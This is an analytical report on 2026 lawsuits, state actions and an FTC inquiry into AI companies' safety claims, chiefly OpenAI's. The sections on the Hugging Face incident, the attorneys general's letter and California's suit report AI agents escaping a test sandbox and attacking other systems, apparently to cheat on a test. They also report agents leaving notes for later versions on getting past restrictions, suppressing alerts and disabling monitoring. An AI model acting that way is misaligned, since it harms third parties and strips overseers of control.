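Only the counts for deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation are mainly about false statements. Florida's test for deception is close to the FTC's, but its penalties are very different. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, even a company's first, and "willful" includes cases where the company should have known better.

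Florida's count about children's data does not depend on any safety claim. Florida alleges that OpenAI violates the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by collecting personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The law covers services directed to children and companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data. Florida infers OpenAI's knowledge from widespread reports that children use chatbots, which is weaker than showing that OpenAI knew a particular user was under 13.

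### What OpenAI said and what Florida alleges

When announcing the lawsuit, the Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI of deploying a harmful product "while falsely assuring users it was safe." The complaint does not match each of OpenAI's assurances with particular facts, but its allegations correspond to them roughly as follows.

| What OpenAI said | Contrary facts that Florida alleges |
|---|---|
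| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" (LinkedIn) | The free version does not check ages, parental controls work only if a family links its accounts, and researchers posing as teenagers got plans for drug use and extreme diets |
| Safety is "core to our mission" (website) | OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term safety, but gave it 1% to 2% |
| ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (no quotation) | OpenAI tested its GPT-4o model for one week instead of months, so that it could release it a day before a Google model |
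| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" (Altman) | AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of answers about news in an international study, and ChatGPT invented court cases that lawyers then cited |
| ChatGPT can help people manage their health (social media posts) | In one study, people who used AI to identify an illness did no better than people who tried on their own |

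Florida's best example is the statement about teenagers. OpenAI addressed it to parents, and a claim about children's safety would clearly matter to them. The word "helps" is a weak promise, but "by default" suggests that teenagers get protection without anyone switching it on. That protection is difficult to provide if OpenAI does not know which users are teenagers. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, later told reporters that the company had parental controls, break reminders and "age-appropriate model protections," according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

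Florida's evidence may be too old to show that the LinkedIn post was false, however. Much of its evidence about ChatGPT and teenagers comes from before September 2025, when OpenAI introduced parental controls. This includes the researchers' tests and the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, which also prompted questions at the FTC. The complaint does not date the post. If OpenAI published it after adding the controls, the state will need newer evidence.

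Florida also uses this statement in its fraud count, which will be harder to prove. Fraud normally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false and that someone relied on it. Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but "should have known" describes carelessness rather than fraud. The state also asserts that Florida consumers relied on OpenAI's safety claims, but it doesn't identify anyone who did.

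The mission statement is a weaker basis for either count. OpenAI's full sentence defines safety as increasing AI's good effects by "mitigating the negative ones," so the company can say it promised to reduce harm, not eliminate it. A court might also consider any mission statement too vague to be false.

The promise of 20% of computing power is much more precise. If the figure of 1% to 2% is right, OpenAI delivered at most a tenth of what it promised. But Florida does not list this promise among the statements it calls deceptive, perhaps because it mattered to few ChatGPT users.

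Florida has good evidence about OpenAI's safety testing but does not quote the claim it disputes. It alleges that Altman personally overruled employees who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, and that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. It also quotes OpenAI's preparedness team admitting that the testing was "squeezed." These allegations resemble those that watchdogs make about safety frameworks, and Florida cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it says required extensive evaluation and outside auditors for high-risk systems. But it does not allege that GPT-4o was high-risk under the framework, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI broke that commitment.

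Florida's allegations about reliability improve on CAIDP's 2023 complaint, in which CAIDP never identified the misleading impression that OpenAI's warnings had failed to correct. Florida describes specific advertisements, including one in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm, and notes that they do not mention mistakes. A Florida lawyer whom a court fined $1,000 over AI-assisted research is a plausible victim of such advertising, though lawyers have a duty to check their sources. OpenAI can reply that it warns users about errors elsewhere, and that nobody takes "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" literally.

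Florida also quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. As in CAIDP's complaint, the disclosure is better evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk than that it deceived anyone, so it mainly helps the negligence claims.

### The harms that no false statement caused

The most serious Florida incidents in the complaint have little to do with deception. In April 2025, a student killed two people and injured six at Florida State University after ChatGPT had allegedly answered his questions about weapons and the campus. The state also says that a man accused of killing two University of South Florida graduate students used the chatbot to plan the crime. The people asking for help in these cases wanted to do harm and their victims were not using ChatGPT, so the deaths did not result from anyone believing that ChatGPT was safe.

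These incidents fit the negligence, product-liability and nuisance counts better. OpenAI has already contested similar claims in private lawsuits over the FSU shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's arguments that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not legally a product. If Florida's courts accept the second argument, the state could lose its two defective-product counts. The deceptive-practices count would survive because Florida's consumer law covers services as well as goods.

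### The case against Altman

Altman is a defendant in every count except fraud. Florida alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features to release, and it devotes a long section of the complaint to his honesty. Much of that section comes from an April 2026 article in *The New Yorker*, so the state will need its own witnesses and documents to prove the claims.

In one example, Altman allegedly assured OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, but the board then learned that the panel had not approved some of them. In another, he allegedly told OpenAI's president in 2023 that lawyers had said a new model did not need a safety review. When asked about this, OpenAI's general counsel wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression." The complaint notes that Altman has called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person."

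Altman allegedly made these statements to colleagues and directors, not to customers. Florida can use them mainly as evidence that he knew about gaps in safety testing while the company was advertising its commitment to safety. That knowledge could make him personally responsible and the violations willful.

### OpenAI's detour through federal court

OpenAI moved the lawsuit to federal court, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon, and in July Florida asked to have it sent back (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Florida had prepared for this by writing in its complaint that it was making no federal claims and cited federal laws only to show what public policy required.

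A federal judge returned the case to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (September 10, 2026). The judge held that a state consumer-protection claim based on a violation of federal law did not give the federal court jurisdiction, and that federal law had not entirely displaced the state's claims. The dispute over jurisdiction had taken up most of the summer.

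### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally keep its models from high-risk hacking. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models.

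The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's complaint. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The agents were apparently trying to cheat on their own test by stealing the answers.

OpenAI did not notice the intrusion. Hugging Face detected it and reported it to the FBI, and OpenAI established only afterward that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21.

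Companies had been describing the security of their tests for years, and outsiders had almost no way to check these claims. Although losing control of an AI agent is not deceptive in itself, the incident gave state investigators a victim with its own technical records and forced OpenAI to explain publicly how it ran its tests.

### Fifteen attorneys general write to Altman

In an August 3 letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, including Uthmeier and the attorneys general of Pennsylvania and Texas, told Altman that OpenAI's products might pose an "imminent risk" to their states. California's attorney general did not sign. The signatories told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents and not to punish employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity. They also told the company to stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could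 show it could control them.

OpenAI could legally ignore the letter's last demand because the letter was not a court order. It had more reason to obey the first, since a court can penalize a company for destroying evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit.

The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and privacy laws, but did not identify a false statement. They relied mainly on OpenAI's account, Hugging Face's technical report and news stories. According to Reuters reporting they quoted, OpenAI had missed several warnings. In earlier tests, for example, monitoring systems had been found disconnected, and an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about getting around the company's restrictions.

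Watchdogs usually complain that companies test too little, but the attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop testing. OpenAI's safety frameworks depend on knowing how well a model can hack, which is hard to find out without letting the model try. The attorneys general partly dealt with this problem by asking for a pause only until OpenAI could run the tests safely.

The states would also have to connect an internal test to consumer law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but the company had not offered that model to customers. Consumer-protection laws generally cover what a company sells and how it advertises, so a state would have to show that OpenAI misled customers about the testing, or use a different law.

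### Florida asks for a halt, and eight more states sue

On September 28, as part of its existing case, Florida asked the state court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the state cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked outside servers and entered government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge.

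Florida's motion went far beyond its June complaint, which asked the court to make OpenAI warn users properly, stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and obtain parents' consent before collecting children's data. A judge who found an advertisement false could order OpenAI to withdraw it, but would need a different reason to stop the company from building models. Uthmeier's reason was that OpenAI could not properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The motion is the latest known filing in the case, and the court is not known to have ruled on it by early December.

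Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona and West Virginia had signed the August letter. Xinhua reports that the eight states accused the company of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the suits also raised the danger of AI agents that hack. Some of the states wanted to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving AI unless the company could show that such models were aligned with human values.

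### California's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating the Hugging Face attack by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a *Politico* report, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start." Bonta already had some oversight of OpenAI's safety practices under the agreement that let the company restructure in 2025.

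His office subpoenaed OpenAI. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI supplied a "smattering" of public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. The state says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

OpenAI disputes this account. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had "engaged constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to do so, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

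OpenAI did admit to California that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is alarming, but the introduction to the state's complaint does not explain what counts as a loss of control. The term could cover anything from an agent opening a prohibited website to another attack like the one on Hugging Face. California says it cannot tell how serious the incidents were because OpenAI will not provide the details. If so, OpenAI has a weak basis for complaining that the state overstates the number's significance.

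### The assurances California calls misleading

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. Unlike Florida, it did not sue Altman. It brought its claims under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and California's public nuisance law.

The UCL claim includes an allegation of deception. According to the state, OpenAI repeatedly assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them, and also said it kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. But the state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.

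These assurances are better material for a deception case than most of the statements Florida chose, because a court can determine whether someone was watching a test without deciding what "safe" means. If OpenAI said that its oversight was constant and then learned about a two-day attack from the victim, the statement looks false. But much will depend on the exact wording, and the introduction to the complaint only paraphrases the assurances. OpenAI might have said only that it was working toward constant oversight, or that it monitored particular kinds of tests.

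California may find it harder to show who was likely to be misled. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails probably never thinks about how OpenAI secures its test environments, but a business that connects OpenAI's agents to its own systems has much more reason to care. The state alleges that OpenAI misled both its customers and the public, and its case will probably be strongest if it concentrates on these business customers.

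The state also says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies," but the introduction does not name them. If they include a published safety framework, the claim resembles the Midas Project's February allegation against OpenAI. Customers cannot have relied on the policies if they are confidential, but a breach could still show that OpenAI's public assurances were untrue.

Boone's report describes further evidence from OpenAI itself. In October, the company disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The October disclosure, unlike the warnings OpenAI had published with GPT-4, came too late to correct any false impression customers had gained from the assurances California is challenging.

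### Public nuisance

The nuisance claim does not require a false statement. California argues that the way OpenAI develops AI endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer, whether or not they use its products. This fits what happened to Hugging Face better than a deception claim would, because the company was harmed by the agents' attack, not by a deceptive advertisement.

OpenAI could argue that a public nuisance has to be a continuing danger to the community, and that it has fixed the faults that led to the July attack. To show that the danger continues, the state lists similar attacks by OpenAI's agents that were discovered later, including attacks on a foreign government's health databases. The state also says that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

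Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions or goals. These improvements could help OpenAI argue that a court order is unnecessary. His point about other labs is a fair criticism of Bonta's priorities, but it does not answer the deception claim, because competitors' failure to control their tests would not excuse OpenAI if it told customers that its own were under control.

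California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

### SB 53 and the advocates' complaints

California's complaint doesn't mention SB 53 in its caption or introduction, and Boone and Johnson don't mention it in their reports on the lawsuit. The Hugging Face attack might have seemed an obvious occasion for the first case under SB 53, since OpenAI's safety frameworks cover both hacking and loss of control.

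The state can still use a violation of SB 53 to prove an unlawful practice under the UCL without a separate claim. It also has good reasons to prefer the UCL, because that law lets it seek an injunction and does not treat an honest mistake as a complete defense.

Neither state credits an advocacy group's complaint to a regulator. Florida does use advocacy groups' research, citing a survey by Common Sense Media and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests of ChatGPT with invented teenage users. It also relies on private lawsuits by the families of people who died. It does not cite the complaints that CAIDP and EPIC had sent to the FTC, although it makes some of the same arguments about false answers. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarized the case on the day Florida filed it. California's introduction cites no advocacy complaint either, but it quotes a warning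 by current and former OpenAI employees about an "irreversible loss of control."

Advocates therefore contributed to Florida's case as researchers. The state could use a test of ChatGPT directly as evidence, whereas a complaint to the FTC would mostly have shown that others had made similar accusations.

### Four nonprofits sue without waiting for a regulator

On November 12, four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, which had been writing to Bonta about OpenAI since 2024. One of their lawyers works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which in September had helped check OpenAI's compliance with its 2025 agreement.

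The nonprofits want an injunction that would block further development of the most advanced AI models. Their complaint, filed by Platkin LLP and other lawyers, relies only on the UCL. It begins with the Hugging Face attack, then describes other incidents, including an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt by OpenAI's agents to hack a university's digital library.

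The complaint's opening pages call the companies "frank" about the dangers of AI and agree with them, rather than accusing them of deceiving anyone about safety. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. These statements would make a deception claim harder, because the companies publicly announced the risks they would be accused of hiding.

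Florida and the nonprofits quote some of the same material in their complaints, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world." Florida uses the remark to show that Altman knew about dangers that OpenAI's marketing left out, while the nonprofits use it as an admission that the companies are doing something too dangerous to continue. This suits the nonprofits' demand that the companies stop the work rather than describe it differently.

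The main advantage of suing is that it forces a response, whereas the FTC can ignore a complaint. A company that doesn't answer a lawsuit risks losing by default, and a judge has to rule on its objections, usually in public. The nonprofits could also choose their own defendants and remedy without relying on an agency to share their priorities.

Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits cannot collect civil penalties and must show that they lost money or property. California's highest court has held that the staff time and money an organization spends responding to a harmful practice can sometimes meet this requirement, so the nonprofits have a chance. If they lose, the companies can cite the ruling against the next group that sues, whereas the FTC's silence sets no precedent.

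The companies will also argue that legislators should decide whether to halt a whole industry's research. This objection is serious, but it applies much less to Bonta's case, where the state mainly wants one company to test its models safely and describe its safeguards truthfully.

The nonprofits also had to sue before they could demand any documents. They relied on news reports that AI companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of incidents. Bonta's office could issue subpoenas before suing, and it had OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents.

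## The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 investigation of AI companies

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Two weeks later, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents. The agency had never publicly resolved its 2023 inquiry into OpenAI.

### What the FTC has confirmed

An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation after the *New York Post* broke the story. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened it in the summer. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarizes reports by CBS and ABC News, adds that officials were examining whether the companies had violated the FTC Act through unfair or deceptive practices. Officials planned to request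 information from the companies and from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The FTC did not name every company involved or specify the conduct it was examining.

Press accounts differ on whether the investigation began before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it did, and *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that it predated OpenAI's disclosure of the attack. A senior FTC official, quoted more cautiously in the Reuters story *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), said that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the attack made the issue more urgent. If the investigation did come first, the FTC has not explained what prompted it.

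METR's role is also unclear. Capelouto and Gold described the group as a subject of the investigation, but the official told Reuters only that the FTC planned to demand information and testimony from it. The FTC can demand both from witnesses it does not suspect of wrongdoing, and METR could be a useful witness because it has tested leading companies' models.

Curi (2026) first reported, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the FTC sent its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to say more, so the known details of their contents come from Curi's unnamed source, who said each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside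 AI organizations later.

The request for marketing materials suggests that FTC staff are considering whether the companies' public claims were deceptive, since staff would need those claims to compare with what happened. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC." Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, found no statement from Anthropic in the press reports. The FTC is not known to have charged either company by early December.

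No advocacy complaint is known to have contributed to the investigation. The FTC already had CAIDP's and EPIC's complaints about OpenAI, and staff may have consulted them, but the officials who spoke to reporters mentioned only Ferguson's concerns and the Hugging Face attack. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the attack on September 29, when the investigation was already well under way.

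Ferguson's public remarks also suggest that he is unlikely to support groups that want new AI safety laws. In September he accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, Walker reports. He also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But he thinks existing law should apply to AI companies, and suggested that developers should be liable if they tell agents to run cybersecurity tests that end in real hacks.

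### Three orders over exaggerated claims

Most of the FTC's AI cases have been against companies that exaggerated what their products could do. Three of these cases show the evidence the agency has relied on and the outcomes it obtained.

| Company and product | Claim | Evidence the FTC cited | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, a tool for detecting AI-written text | It was 98% accurate | Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text | No payment; Workado must have reliable evidence for such claims, notify customers and file compliance reports |
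| DoNotPay, an online legal service | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | The company had not tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers, and a ban on claiming to match professionals without evidence |
| Evolv, AI security scanners used in schools | They detected weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that a student used in a stabbing, and flagged items such as laptops | A ban on unsupported claims, and a right for some schools to cancel their contracts |

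All three companies settled, so no court tested the FTC's evidence. DoNotPay paid even though it had not violated an earlier order, because a company can agree in a settlement to pay money that the FTC might struggle to win in court.

These cases had support from both parties. The Evolv and DoNotPay orders date from the last months of the Biden administration, and the Workado order is from August 2025, under Ferguson. Ferguson had also voted for the DoNotPay case as a commissioner, as Keith Fentonmiller notes in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026).

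### Why a performance figure is easier to enforce

Workado's accuracy claim was easy to check because it contained a number. Anyone with enough samples of human and AI writing could run them through the tool and count the mistakes. The FTC did not need the company's internal emails or to work out what customers thought "accurate" meant.

Some AI safety claims would be fairly easy to test. If a company advertised that its chatbot refused 98% of requests for help with biological weapons, researchers could send it such requests and count the refusals, though they would have to agree on which requests to use. But researchers have found that many AI benchmarks are poor measures of what they are supposed to measure. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) cited this problem in a joint comment to the FTC. They opposed making benchmark results mandatory for now, but thought the results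 could help substantiate claims that companies choose to make.

A claim such as "we test our models thoroughly before release" is harder to enforce, because the FTC must first establish what customers would understand by "thoroughly." A promise to keep catastrophic risk low is even harder to enforce, because a year without a catastrophe does not show that the safeguards work, and a company can badly misjudge the probability of a rare event without being dishonest.

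The DoNotPay case suggests a way around part of this problem. The FTC charged that DoNotPay had no adequate basis for comparing its chatbot to a lawyer, so it did not have to prove that the chatbot was worse. The agency could similarly ask OpenAI what evidence the company had when it told customers that its test environments were secure. If nobody had seriously checked whether an agent could get out, the claim would have been unsupported even before the Hugging Face attack.

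The Evolv case is probably the closest precedent for the current investigation, because the company sold a safety product and a knife that its scanners missed showed they could fail. The escape of OpenAI's agents is similar evidence that OpenAI's containment can fail. As in California's lawsuit, much will depend on the exact wording of OpenAI's safety claims.

### The Rytr reversal

The FTC's case against Rytr concerned a writing tool that could turn a few words from a user into a detailed customer review, including details the user had not supplied. The case was different because the FTC did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating what its product could do. The 2024 order banned the company from selling any service for generating reviews.

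Ferguson dissented partly because he thought the FTC had not shown substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes Ferguson's warning that punishing a company for what others might do with its general-purpose tool would stretch the agency's authority and discourage innovation. Ferguson quoted his dissent a few months later, when he objected to FTC staff speculating about the effects of partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. He wanted the government to give the industry "the space to realize its full potential." The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, concluding that it had unduly burdened AI innovation.

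Zweifel-Keegan sees the Hugging Face attack as a turning point, after which the FTC appeared to be going "full tilt" at the companies involved. The agency's tone has changed, but Ferguson's legal position may have changed less. He objected in Rytr that nobody had demonstrated harm, whereas Hugging Face suffered a real attack. OpenAI also ran the agents itself, so the FTC would not have to hold it responsible for a customer's misuse. Ferguson made this point at a Reuters event on September 25, arguing that nobody asks what to do about a tool that does what someone tells it to do.

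An unfairness case over the attack would therefore be much stronger than the one CAIDP brought about GPT-4 in 2023. Hugging Face could not reasonably have avoided an attack that came from another company's test, and it is hard to see what benefit outweighed the harm. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury to consumers. Hugging Face is a business, but the agency has treated businesses as consumers before.

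### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a different use of its deception authority. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns companies that steer their models' answers toward goals users do not expect. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to write a statement about state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs." The commission, which has five seats, voted 2–0 to publish the proposal. The public comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC is not known to have adopted a final version.

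The FTC argued that AI companies have advertised, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answers they can, so consumers reasonably expect a model to aim for the truth. In the FTC's view, a company that secretly steers its model toward an ideological goal may therefore be deceiving them. The company may be able to avoid this by clearly disclosing the goal, but not by pointing out that a state law required the steering. The FTC gave Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example of such a law and argued that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with Section 5.

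The new proposal differs considerably from the FTC's cases against Workado and DoNotPay. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm blog, the FTC's earlier AI initiatives largely concerned claims about what products could do. The proposal would have the agency judge what a model was trying to do when it answered.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), three nonprofits that work on digital rights, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Their main objection was that the First Amendment protects developers' choices about what their models say, much as it protects a newspaper's editing. They argued that the FTC was discriminating against one side of a political debate by criticizing developers who adjust a model to correct for "historical injustices" or promote "equity". They also argued that language models have no neutral starting point to return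 to, because developers must make choices about values to turn a raw model into a useful product.

The groups' objections to the FTC's evidence are harder to answer. The agency requires companies to substantiate their claims, but it cited no survey or complaint data on what consumers expect from AI. It quoted xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The groups replied that these are different promises, which customers can compare. Fentonmiller added that the FTC had not identified any false advertisement or deceived consumer. He also recalled that in 2004 the agency declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant evaluating the news itself.

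Mike Masnick went further in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), calling the proposal a pretext for punishing answers that Trump's supporters dislike. The proposal's examples partly support that suspicion. But a narrower version of the theory would be sound. Most people would call it deceptive if a company advertised a neutral financial adviser and secretly trained it to recommend a sponsor's funds. The three nonprofits accept that the FTC can pursue specific false statements that cause commercial harm. The proposal goes wrong by inferring a broad promise of accuracy from general marketing and applying it to contested political questions.

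The proposal also has little legal force. A policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, according to the law firm BCLP. The three nonprofits argue that the proposal cannot override a state law, and that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception.

### What the shift means for complainants

An advocacy group now has a reasonable chance of interesting the FTC in a false claim about security or performance, especially if an incident has already shown the claim to be wrong. Even critics of the FTC's AI policy proposal want this kind of enforcement. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urged the agency to focus on its core mission of protecting consumers, and the joint comment listed "security representations" among the subjects over which the FTC has ample authority.

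A complaint about biased answers would probably do worse. CAIDP and EPIC asked the FTC to treat bias as a harm, but under the proposed statement a company that corrected for bias without saying so might be accused of deception. The proposal would also do little to support their argument that false answers are deceptive in themselves, because an ordinary mistake does not involve steering. It might be more useful against companion chatbots. If a company presents an app as a caring friend but designs it to sell upgrades at emotional moments, as the Replika complaint alleged, the company has arguably steered it toward an undisclosed goal. But the FTC wrote mainly about ideology, so a group would have to persuade it to apply the same reasoning to sales.

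Advocacy groups may also be able to base complaints on the voluntary safety commitments the companies made at the White House on September 29. Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to be able to enforce them, and this administration might care more about promises made to the president than about a company's own safety framework. But Walker reports that the commitments resemble what the companies were already doing, and a company that breaks one could still say it had meant to keep it.

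The FTC's dependence on the White House is a risk for any complainant. Ferguson is co-chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which in October told AI companies to report and fix safety incidents immediately. The administration's interest in such incidents helps groups that complain about them, but the FTC canceled the Rytr order less than 15 months after issuing it and could lose interest in rogue agents as quickly.

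A complaint about a broken promise in a safety framework is usually better filed with a state, especially California, which can enforce the framework directly under SB 53. The FTC's proposal is unlikely to change this. SB 53 does not obviously conflict with Section 5, because it does not require companies to make their models' answers less truthful.

A group with evidence of a false security claim can send the same complaint to the FTC and the states, as the Consumer Federation of America did in 2025, so it has little reason to choose only one regulator. The FTC would probably benefit most now from a dated list of what Anthropic and OpenAI told customers about containing their agents, with the incidents that contradict each statement. FTC staff have reportedly asked the companies for documents on both, but an outside group may have saved web pages that the companies have since changed.
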